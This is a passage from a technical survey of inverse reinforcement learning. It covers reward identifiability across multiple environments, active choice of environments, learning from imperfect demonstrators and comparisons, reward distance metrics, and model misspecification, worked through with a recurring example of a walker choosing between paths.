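$$r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big].$$

The first part, $d$, comes from a discriminator that takes a demonstration and a state-action pair and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task produced the pair. It is trained with pairs from the same task as positive examples, and pairs from other tasks and from the robot's own attempts as negative examples. Training on related tasks helps the discriminator learn which differences between situations matter.

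The second part helps a robot that has strayed from anything an expert did. The function $p(s)$ estimates how many steps the robot needs to get back to a state in the demonstrations. Training sets $p$ to zero in expert states and pushes it as high as possible elsewhere, but lets it fall by at most a fixed amount per step, so $p$ becomes the length of the shortest known path back. The robot then gets a reward for each step towards the demonstrated states.

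The second part is potential shaping with $-\lambda p$ as the potential, if we ignore discounting and the value at the end of an episode. It makes the task easier to learn without adding information about what the expert wants.

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, block stacking and seven manipulation tasks such as opening a door, with 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. MPG succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average, and the best competitor for each task averaged 24.7 percentage points lower. MPG's success rate ranged from 97.0% for opening a door to 57.6% for locking one.

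PEMIRL averaged 11.0%, but it was at a disadvantage because it had to divide a fixed training budget among many tasks and, unlike the other methods, could not start from a policy cloned from the demonstrations. The best competitor overall, at 40.7%, was a form of behavioural cloning that also used the related tasks. Liu and Zhang take this as a sign that, with so few demonstrations, inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG no longer had a clear advantage.

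The success rates measure how well the robot learned the task, not how close the reward is to the expert's. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that MPG's reward can't train a new policy from scratch, because it is learned together with the policy it guides. PEMIRL's reward, by contrast, could train a simulated ant with two disabled legs.

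## Narrowing the reward with other demonstrations and other data

Instead of relying on assumptions, an observer can collect a different kind of data. More walks from home to the shop would only reduce the noise in the estimated sum of the two weights. New data shrink the identified set only if at least two rewards in the set predict different results.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than either source alone if each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not. They also note that most kinds of data from one fixed environment have similar ambiguities. Changing the environment is therefore a natural thing to try.

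### A second place to watch

Suppose the same walker also goes from an office to the station. One path there is paved, and the other has a stretch of grass but no gate. The total for the grassy path is just $\theta_{\text{grass}} = -1.5$, so the walker takes it on 18.2% of walks. At the true weights, one walk at each site has the curvature matrices

$$H_{\text{home}} = 0.197\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{office}} = 0.149\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

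The flat direction is $(1,-1)$ for the home matrix and $(0,1)$ for the office matrix, because the office walks involve no gates. The curvatures of independent walks add up, and the sum has no flat direction, so unlimited walks at both sites would determine both weights. In general, a combination of weights stays undetermined only if it is flat in every environment the observer has watched.

The estimate of the gate's weight is the total at home minus the total at the office, so it inherits the errors of both. With $n$ walks at each site, its standard error is

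$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{0.197} + \frac{1}{0.149}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{11.8}{n}}.$$

| Walks at each site | Standard error, grass | Standard error, gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The true weight of the gate is 0.5, so with an error of 1.54 the estimate is almost no help in telling whether the walker likes gates. The formula even understates the uncertainty for five walks, because about half the time the walker makes the same choice on all five walks at one site or the other, and the gate's weight then has no finite estimate. Even with a hundred walks at each site, the 95% interval usually includes zero. Its half-width falls to 0.5 only at about 180 walks per site.

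The subtraction also assumes that the walker feels the same about grass in both places. If the grass near the station is muddier, the observer will attribute the difference to the gate.

### Two environments or two discount factors

The same idea works without features, when every state-action pair has its own reward. One environment then leaves the whole value function free. A second environment brings another unknown value function, but also another policy that the same reward must explain. Writing $\tilde\pi$, $\tilde v$, $\tilde T$ and $\tilde\gamma$ for the second environment, we get

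$$\lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \lambda\log\tilde\pi(a \mid s) + \tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s'),$$

because both sides equal $r(s,a)$. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 of these equations and only 40 unknown values.

Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, either no reward explains both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant. They define "enough" by dropping the policy terms from the equation. Any solution of the remaining equation is a change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in both environments, so it changes neither policy. They call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if $v$ or $\tilde v$ is constant in every such solution. A constant potential only adds the same amount to every reward.

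The environments can even have the same transitions, as long as the agents discount the future differently. Suppose the walker reaches the grass on the first step of the meadow path and the gate on the second. The log-odds of taking the meadow are then $\theta_{\text{grass}} + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{gate}}$. The original walker has $\gamma = 1$ and log-odds of −1. A second walker with the same tastes but $\gamma = 0.5$ has log-odds of −1.25 and crosses the meadow on 22.3% of walks, compared with 26.9% for the original walker. Subtracting the second walker's log-odds from the original walker's gives $0.5\,\theta_{\text{gate}} = 0.25$, so the gate's weight is 0.5.

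That answer depends on a difference of less than five percentage points. With 100 walks from each walker, the standard error of the gate's weight is 0.66, nearly twice the error from 100 walks at each of the two sites. If the second walker's discount factor is 0.9, it is 3.2. Unlimited walks would determine the weight in all these cases, but the closer the discount factors are, the more the subtraction magnifies sampling error. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their theorem. How well it works with estimated policies depends on the conditioning of the linear system, which they measure by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constant.)

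### A rank test

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair covers every possible function on the states, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent test that a computer can run directly. For $n$ states and actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, let $T^i_a$ be the transition matrix for action $a$ in environment $i$, and stack the matrices as follows:

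$$M = \begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Soft-optimal policies in the two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if $M$ has rank $2n-1$. The matrix has $2n$ columns, one for each unknown value, and its rank is at most $2n-1$ because the policies never determine the constant. If the rank is lower, the reward has $2n - \operatorname{rank}(M)$ free parameters, including the constant. The test uses no demonstrations, so an observer can run it before recording any.

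For example, suppose a walker's world has two places, home and the meadow, and at every step, forever, the walker can stay or go to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. With two states, the test requires a rank of 3.

| Second environment | Rank of $M$ | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the first | 2 | 2 |
| Attempts to move fail half the time | 3 | 1 |
| Same transitions, discount factor 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

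Rolland and colleagues find that when only the discount factor changes, the test becomes the same as the condition for identifying a state-only reward from a single environment. This condition requires chains of choices to link all the states, which they do not do in the original two-route example.

A tiny error in one entry can raise the rank of a matrix, so an observer who has only estimated the transitions needs the test to pass by a margin. Rolland and colleagues show that the test holds for the true matrices if each estimated matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the truth in spectral norm and the second-smallest singular value of the estimated $M$ exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$. With five actions, discount factors of 0.9 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this threshold is 0.028.

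All 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions passed the test, each with the required rank of 35. A 100-square grid also passed when a moving agent had a 40% chance of landing on a random neighbouring square in one environment and a 20% chance in the other. These experiments used the exact policies, so they show what unlimited demonstrations could determine, not what a few would.

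#### What no number of environments can settle

Some variables, such as the weather, or the stock market for a small investor, change in the same way whatever the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. For example, a walker may love or hate rain, but their choice of path doesn't change the weather. Adding a bonus of 10 to the reward for every rainy day therefore affects no decision in any environment where this is true. The bonus can make predictions worse only once the walker has a way to avoid the rain.

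In Rolland and colleagues' investment model, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts at random. The model has 400 states, so the test requires a rank of 799. With two firms whose productivity varied by different amounts, the rank was 552, which leaves 248 free numbers. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. A version of the test adapted to features showed that the policies determined all three weights exactly, without the usual free constant.

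An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a particular third environment does not need to determine the reward fully. It is enough that watching an expert there would not narrow the reward any further, because then every reward that fits the first two environments gives an optimal policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition, in which adding the third environment must raise the rank by exactly $n$. In a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind's direction was random and outside the agent's control, the reward was never fully determined. But once they had four experts from grids with different wind patterns, further experts did not narrow the reward, and the inferred reward gave the right policy under a new pattern.

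### Choosing where to watch next

The rank test shows whether a set of environments is sufficient, but not which environment is the most efficient. Suppose the observer can observe at most ten walks, and finds a third site where one path is paved and the other has a gate and no grass.

| Where the ten walks take place | Standard error of the gate's weight |
|---|---|
| All at home | no limit |
| Five at home, five at the office | 1.54 |
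| All at the gate-only site | 0.65 |

The gate-only site measures the gate's weight directly, so the estimate avoids the second error that subtraction would add. The walker's choices there are also closer to even, so each one is more informative. An observer who wants both weights would still need another site to measure the grass's weight.

#### Designing the environment from scratch

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can choose any transitions and who sees an optimal agent's complete policy in each environment. Rewards depend only on the state. Their method begins with a knockout tournament between states. For each pair, the agent can stay in its current state forever or switch to the other, and its choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can pair up all the remaining states, so each round halves the number of candidates. After two tournaments, the experimenter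 knows the best and the worst state.

In every other state, the agent then chooses between two actions. One keeps it where it is, and the other is a gamble that permanently sends it to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If we set the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1, an agent that is indifferent between the two actions has a reward of $1-\alpha$ in its current state. The experimenter searches for this $\alpha$ in all states at once by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the tournaments take about 14 environments and the gambles about 7. In general, the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ the accuracy. As always with a perfectly optimal agent, the demonstrations don't determine the reward's scale or additive constant.

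An experimenter can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't make the mouse jump to an arbitrary place, so Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing from a fixed list of possible environments. For each environment, the rule finds the smallest volume of remaining rewards that any possible answer would eliminate, then picks the environment where that volume is largest. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to eliminate nearly the same volume. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never eliminates more rewards late in the sequence than it would have earlier. Computing the rule exactly is impractical, so they approximate it by sampling environments and rewards.

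They tested repeated experiments on a simulated agent in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the others had none. They first tried standard selection rules on 100 different single mazes, with ten settings each. Even the best combination got some square's reward wrong by more than 5.

#### Choosing with a likelihood model

Amin and Singh's agent never makes a mistake. Villin and colleagues choose environments for a soft-optimal expert, using the curvature matrix as the measure of information. Let $H_k$ be the total curvature of the demonstrations so far and $H_P$ the curvature that one more round in environment $P$ would add. The information gain of $P$ is

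$$g_k(P) = \big\|H_k^{-1/2}\,H_P\,H_k^{-1/2}\big\|,$$

the largest ratio, over all directions in reward space, of new information to information already collected. (The inverse skips directions that no available environment can inform.)

When an environment offers a single two-way choice, the gain is the curvature of that choice times the variance of the current estimate of the total that the choice measures. After five walks at home and five at the office, another walk at either site has a gain of 0.2. A walk at the gate-only site has a gain of $0.235 \times 2.36 = 0.55$, so the observer should go there next.

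These figures use the true weights, which an observer does not know. An early estimate may be so poor that the computed gains are misleading, and the method therefore has two phases:

1. Visit the available environments in rotation until the reward estimate is reliable.
2. Compute the gain of every environment at the current estimate, watch the expert in the one with the highest gain, update the estimate, and repeat.

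The guarantee concerns the worst loss in true value, entropy bonus included, across all the available environments. Suppose the first phase uses at most half the budget, and the rounds are not too large. With high probability, the loss after $N$ demonstrations is then at most of the order

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{N},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the available environments together can reveal, and $d_\star$ is an effective dimension, equal to $d_U$ for deterministic environments at a temperature of 1. The number of environments does not appear. For plain rotation, their analysis gives a similar bound with the number of environments in place of $d_U$, because rotation keeps returning to environments that have little left to reveal.

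The number of environments does affect the length of the first phase. The length that the theorem requires also depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues could not compute it. They gave the first phase a third of the budget instead, and also tried skipping it. The table uses the same test and score as the earlier comparison with behavioural cloning. The score is the worst loss in unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, so lower is better. The expert demonstrated in ten training environments, except in the first row, where each run used one of the ten.

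| How the method chose environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier adaptive method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

In the evenly varied set, nearly all of the improvement comes from using several environments, and the way they are chosen hardly matters. In the unevenly varied set, rotation does little better than behavioural cloning, which scored 20.01, while active choice removes about a third of the loss. Active choice concentrated on environments from which rewards transfer well to most of the others, and on one that was unlike the rest.

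The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 small mazes, where active choice without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that rotation reached with 100. This version has no guarantee, and the two-phase method matched it only after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues suggest that their required first phase is too cautious, perhaps because the active rule already starts with environments that give information about new directions.

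The theory does not fully explain the results with ten environments either. The bound favours active choice when there are more environments than identifiable directions, and a reward with a separate weight for each of 20 states probably has more than ten identifiable directions.

### Demonstrators with known limits

Besides changing the environment, an observer can learn more about the reward by watching other people pursue the same goal in the same place, even if none of them is very good at it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer knows an upper limit $\epsilon$ on how far each demonstrator's average total reward falls short of the best possible. For each demonstrator, the method keeps every reward under which the shortfall is within the limit, and then it intersects these sets. It does not use a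 softmax formula or a temperature.

For the walker, who takes the meadow on 26.9% of walks, let $w$ be the meadow's unknown total. The best possible average is 0 if $w$ is negative and $w$ if it is positive, so the condition is

$$\max(0,w) - 0.269\,w \le \epsilon.$$

The first walker's true shortfall is 0.269. An observer who knows only that the shortfall is at most 0.269 can conclude that $w$ lies between −1 and 0.37. Doubling the limit widens the range to between −2 and 0.74. If a second walker takes the meadow on 5% of walks and loses at most 0.05 on average, the values of $w$ consistent with both walkers run from −1 to 0.05. The soft-optimal model would have given $w = -1$ from the first walker alone, but only by assuming that the walker's lapses follow one particular formula.

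The zero reward stays in the set however tight the limits are, as in Ng and Russell's theorem. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over some poor baseline, such as random behaviour.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set as long as the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and show that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that nobody has shown before, divided by the number of pairs already shown. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 10% of its time on others, the set shrinks if its limit is below 0.002. The set can also shrink when the limit is higher than this.

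They also prove that the observer can recover what a perfect demonstrator would have shown without seeing one. This requires that the imperfect demonstrators together cover enough of the task and that the limits be nearly exact, since a loose limit excludes few rewards. In a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the others. The score measures how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

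| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection of reward sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The likelihood method barely improved, because it treats frequent behaviour as rewarding and nearly all the demonstrators walked past any given shortcut. Under the soft-optimal model, mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward, but these mistakes came from ignorance and did not follow that pattern.

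In practice, someone has to supply the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by starting with mild values and tightening them while monitoring performance. At best, the method recovers the set of rewards consistent with one perfect demonstrator's behavior in that environment, so even many imperfect walkers on the original two paths can't separate the reward for grass from the reward for gates.

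### Comparisons between trajectories

Comparisons can separate them, because the experimenter decides what to compare. If the farmer's coin again puts either no gate or two gates on the meadow path, an observer can learn only the average from the walks. But the observer can also ask the walker whether a meadow walk with no gate is better or worse than one with two. Their rewards differ by $2\,\theta_{\text{gate}} = 1$. If the walker's answers follow the exponential formula at a temperature of 1, the walker will choose the one with two gates 73% of the time. Ten such answers give the gate's weight with a standard error of roughly 0.36, compared with 1.54 for ten walks split between two sites.

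Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine. If people compare only complete trajectories from the usual starting states, their answers remove the ambiguity due to chance outcomes but not the ambiguity due to potential shaping, such as the bonus of 5 for entering the meadow with its matching penalty for leaving. Letting people also compare fragments of trajectories removes that ambiguity too. For example, a walker asked to choose between entering the meadow and doing nothing would be indifferent under the original reward but would enter 99% of the time under the shaped one. Comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward completely, except on transitions that can never happen.

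These results assume that people pick the worse of two trajectories more often when the two are closer in total reward, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how often they make mistakes. A person who never makes mistakes gives less information. If the walker never made mistakes, one answer would show that they like gates, but repeating the question would not show how much. Depending on the environment, error-free comparisons of fragments may leave only the scale of the reward undetermined, or much more.

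Choices between gambles recover some of the information that error-free answers lose. Suppose the walker must choose between a meadow walk with two gates, worth −0.5, and a lottery between a gateless meadow walk, worth −1.5, and the paved path, worth 0. The walker is indifferent when the chance of the gateless meadow walk is one third, which fixes the gate's weight at minus one third of the weight for grass. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free choices between all such lotteries determine the reward up to its scale, potential shaping and unreachable transitions.

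The scale therefore comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes. Assuming the wrong temperature rescales the weights, as it does with demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues warn that the sizes of differences could not be inferred at all under many other kinds of noise.

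## Checking whether the recovered reward can be used

After fitting a reward to the walker's demonstrations, an observer may want to know what the reward can be used for. The easiest check requires only some demonstrations that the observer kept out of the fit.

### Held-out likelihood

The observer fits the reward to some of the demonstrations and computes the average log-probability that the fitted model gives to the rest. An average of zero would be perfect. Suppose the observer has 100 new walks from home, and 27 of them cross the meadow.

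| Where the estimate came from | Sum of the weights | Average log-likelihood of a new walk |
|---|---|---|
| True weights, (−1.5, 0.5) | −1 | −0.583 |
| Unlimited walks, starting from zero, (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −0.583 |
| Five paved walks, prior with standard deviation 1 | −1.18 | −0.587 |
| Five paved walks, prior with standard deviation 3 | −2.74 | −0.80 |
| Five paved walks, no prior, 100 steps | −5.3 | −1.44 |
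| Five paved walks, no prior, 1,000 steps | −7.6 | −2.05 |

Guessing at random would score −0.693, so the two estimates without a prior do worse than guessing, and they get worse the longer the program runs. Held-out likelihood is therefore a good way to choose how strong a prior to use or when to stop.

The score can't distinguish the first two rows, however many walks the observer holds out, because it tests the predicted behaviour, not the reward behind it.

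An observer with only five walks can't set aside a hundred for testing, so the usual method is to leave out one walk at a time, fit the reward to the other four, and average the five scores. If all five walks took the paved path, the estimate diverges towards minus infinity in every fit, yet it scores almost perfectly because it gives the omitted walk a probability close to 1. If one walk crossed the meadow, the estimate also diverges when that walk is left out. That fit gives the meadow walk a probability close to 0, which sends the average score to minus infinity.

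### Tests in changed environments

To tell the two rewards apart, the observer has to test them in a different setting, as Xu and colleagues did by rearranging the objects in SpriteWorld. Suppose a new site has one path with only a gate and another with nothing. The chance of taking the gate is 0.38 under the weights (−0.5, −0.5) and 0.62 under (−1.5, 0.5).

The observer can now compare likelihoods on new walks at this site. With ten walks, the wrong weights have a higher likelihood than the true ones 13% of the time and tie with them 18% of the time. It takes a little over 40 walks for the true weights to have the higher likelihood 95% of the time. An observer who can get that many walks at a new site may prefer to add them to the fit.

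In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can measure directly what a mistake costs. The usual measure is the expected value difference. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the new environment under the true reward $r$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is best there under the recovered reward. The expected value difference is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\hat\pi).$$

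Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the same quantity as the loss for planning in a new environment. Villin and colleagues' scores were a worst-case version of it, with the entropy bonus included. For a planner who uses the weights (−0.5, −0.5) and always takes the better-looking path, it comes to:

| The two paths | Better path for the walker | Planner's choice | Expected value difference |
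|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and a gate, or nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Grass, or nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| A gate, or nothing | A gate | Nothing | 0.5 |
| Grass, or two gates | Two gates | Grass | 2.5 |

A researcher who tried only the first two environments would find no fault with this reward, so the result depends heavily on the choice of environments. A difference of zero also shows only that the planner chose well. In the second row, the wrong weights still predict that the walker takes the grass 38% of the time, when the true figure is 18%. If the planner is itself a trained policy, the measure also mixes errors in the reward with failures of training.

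### Distances between rewards

A researcher who knows the true reward can also compare it with the recovered one directly, but subtracting them entry by entry doesn't show whether they lead to the same behavior. The shaped reward for the meadow leads to the same walks as the original, even though their entries differ greatly. Meadow totals of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost equal but rank the two paths in opposite orders.

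Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, by redistribution among possible next states, and by multiplication by a positive number. They define a family of distances, called STARC metrics (for standardised reward comparison), that ignore these three changes. One member of the family works as follows:

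1. Choose any fixed policy, and compute its value $V(s)$ in every state under the reward. Replace the reward for each state and action by the average, over possible next states $s'$, of $r(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')$. This removes shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its length as a vector, which removes the scale.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results. The answer lies between 0 and 1.

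Suppose the fixed policy chooses each path half the time in the two-step version of the walk. The original reward is −1 for crossing the meadow and 0 for everything else, so the meadow has a value of −1, the paved path 0, and home −0.5. The first step turns this reward into −0.5 for setting off towards the meadow, +0.5 for setting off on the paved path, and 0 for the rest. It gives the same numbers for the shaped reward, which is +5 for setting off towards the meadow and −6 for crossing it.

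The distance from the true weights depends on the environment:

| Recovered weights | Grass and a gate, or nothing | A gate, or nothing | Three paths: grass, a gate, or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| (−2.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

If someone switches from one policy to another that the recovered reward ranks at least as high, the true loss is at most a constant times the distance times the range of possible total true reward. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance always means that some such switch causes a large true loss. Skalse and Abate prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. EPIC, an earlier distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't use the transition probabilities and, by Skalse and Abate's account, gives weaker guarantees.

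These distances don't depend on the reward's scale, so they suit planning better than prediction. At the gate-only site, the weights (−2.5, 1.5) are at distance 0 from the true reward, but they predict that the walker takes the gate 82% of the time instead of 62%.

All of this requires the true reward, which the observer knows only in a simulation. Without it, the observer can still compute distances between candidate rewards. Two fits that start from the same weights may agree perfectly and both be wrong about gates, so finding the largest distance between any two rewards that the data do not distinguish is more useful. For unlimited walks from home, this distance is 0 at home and 1 at the gate-only site, where some candidates favour the gate and others don't.

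### The worst loss over the plausible rewards

An observer who doesn't know the true reward can report the whole set of rewards that fit the data and work out how badly a decision could turn out under any of them. Lazzati and Metelli note that most methods instead take an arbitrary reward from the set and act as if it were the true one, with no estimate of what this might cost. Given a set $\mathcal{R}$ of plausible rewards and a loss $L(r,x)$ for making the choice $x$ when $r$ is the true reward, they propose

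$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

The best $x$ is the safest choice, and the minimum is the loss that the observer must be ready to accept.

Suppose someone has to choose a path for the walker, and both weights lie between −3 and 3. Unlimited walks from home fix their sum at −1, so the gate's weight is between −3 and 2. At the gate-only site, a chooser who takes the gate with probability $q$ loses up to $2(1-q)$ if the walker likes gates and up to $3q$ if not. The worst-case loss is smallest when these bounds are equal, at $q = 0.4$, where it is 1.2. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

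| What the observer knows | Worst loss at home | Worst loss at the gate-only site |
|---|---|---|
| Only the limits on the weights | 3 | 1.5 |
| Five walks, one over the meadow | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited walks | 0 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited walks, and the walker doesn't like grass | 0 | 0.67 |

The second row uses the 95% interval for the sum, −4.4 to 0.5, so its figures hold only if that interval contains the true value. Five walks are enough to make the choice at home fairly safe, even though they did not establish which path the walker prefers. They are no help in making the choice at the other site.

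Lazzati and Metelli tested their approach on a simulated three-lane road, where a driver called Alice put different values on passing balls, squares and triangles. They wanted to estimate how much more she valued always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which option Alice preferred. The midpoint of the range, 0.2, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have been off by as much as 1.64.

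With finite data, their algorithm's loss is at most the worst loss above plus an estimation error. More data of the same kind reduces only the error. The proof requires a reward that satisfies every constraint with some room to spare, so no demonstrator can be treated as perfectly optimal. The algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another.

### Scoring one candidate at a time

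Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show that estimating the whole set of plausible rewards is infeasible when the environment has a great many states, even if known features describe both the rewards and the transitions. They suggest scoring individual candidates instead. A candidate is more compatible with the demonstrations when the demonstrator comes closer to the highest total reward possible under it. With linear features, the number of samples their algorithm needs to learn the transitions depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

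Kim and colleagues put an upper limit on the same shortfall, but an upper limit never rules out the zero reward. Lazzati and colleagues also allow a lower limit, which can rule it out. Suppose the observer knows that the true shortfall is between 0.2 and 0.3 for the walker who takes the meadow on 26.9% of walks. The meadow's total then lies either between −1.12 and −0.74 or between 0.27 and 0.41. The lower limit rules out a total of zero, but the total could still be positive or negative.

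A poor score is a good reason to reject a reward, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the reward is right, because the rewards (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0.5) have the same shortfall on walks from home.

### When ambiguity is harmless

If the worst loss is zero, the observer can stop worrying about which reward is the true one. Skalse and colleagues' criterion for harmless ambiguity describes this case. Formally, let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be the result the observer wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when

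$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad\text{implies}\quad g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

This is easy to check for a reward built from features. Walks from home leave the direction $(1,-1)$ undetermined, so they are sufficient for any choice in which one path has as many extra gates as extra stretches of grass. They are therefore sufficient when a path crosses two such meadows or when the paved path has roadworks with a known penalty, but not when a path has a gate and no grass.

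Lazzati and Metelli object that the criterion is hard to verify outside simple cases and gives only a yes or a no. The answer is the same whether the results of the rewards in a set differ very slightly or enormously, whereas the worst loss measures the size of the problem.

Skalse and Abate apply the criterion to unrestricted rewards. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the observer uses the reward in the same environment, the ambiguity does not change how policies rank. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the observer knows every best action in every state, the ambiguity does not prevent the observer from finding a best policy, but it can change how the other policies rank, except in trivial environments.

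Once the transition probabilities change, even slightly and in a single state, rewards consistent with the data can be at the maximum distance of 1 from each other. The farmer's coin shows how. When the coin is fair, rewards of $-1+M$ for finding no gate and $-1-M$ for finding two average $-1$ for every $M$, so $M$ cannot be determined from any number of walks. If the coin instead gives no gate 51% of the time, the average becomes $-1 + 0.02M$. With $M$ at 1,000, a path the walker avoided is now worth 19.

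The result therefore depends on allowing rewards of that kind. An observer who can justify assuming that the size of $M$ is at most 5 knows that the average has moved by at most 0.1.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

The reward can pass all of these checks and still be wrong if the demonstrator doesn't behave as the model assumes. For example, a walker might enjoy the meadow, with a total of +1, but forget on half of all days that the meadow path exists. This walker would cross the meadow on 73% of walks if they always remembered the path, but actually crosses it on 37%. The observer, who assumes the walker always considered both paths, infers a total of −0.55.

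More walks only make the observer more confident in the wrong sign. After 1,000 walks, the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to −0.42. Held-out likelihood doesn't reveal the error either, because the fitted weights predict 37% exactly.

Skalse and Abate study this problem in general. The demonstrator turns the true reward into behaviour by one rule, but the observer assumes another and chooses a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. The assumed rule is robust to this error if any reward chosen this way is equivalent to the true one for the intended use.

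If the transition function or the discount factor is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee that the recovered reward is at a distance below 0.5 from the true reward. The mechanism is the same as with the coin. At a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 4,500 for entering the meadow exactly cancels a penalty of 5,000 one step later, so demonstrations cannot reveal the pair. At 0.91, the bonus and penalty add up to −50.

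Learning the demonstrator's behavioural model from the same data as the reward does not easily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that fits both and prefers simple combinations.

### Discounting that is not exponential

Nearly all of these models weight a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Experiments in psychology and economics suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with $k=1$ in which a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of $30$.

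| Where the person is | Value of exercising | Value of going home |
|---|---|---|
| At home, before buying | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 0 |
| At the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | 0 |

The person wants to exercise when buying the membership but no longer wants to on arrival. Every kind of discounting except exponential can produce such reversals. A resolute person exercises anyway, a naive one buys the membership but goes home without exercising, and a sophisticated one foresees the change of mind and never buys the membership.

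The naive buyer pays for a membership and then goes home. If going home is worth nothing, an observer who assumes exponential discounting and optimal choices can explain this only by concluding that buying the membership cost nothing or was a pleasure in itself.

Knowing the right discount function doesn't guarantee that the recovered reward can be used. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator and the eventual user of the reward weight the next step differently, and the agent's choices affect where it goes, then for every reward there is another that produces the same demonstrations but a different policy for the user. This result applies to noisy versions of all three kinds of person, in environments where every episode ends.

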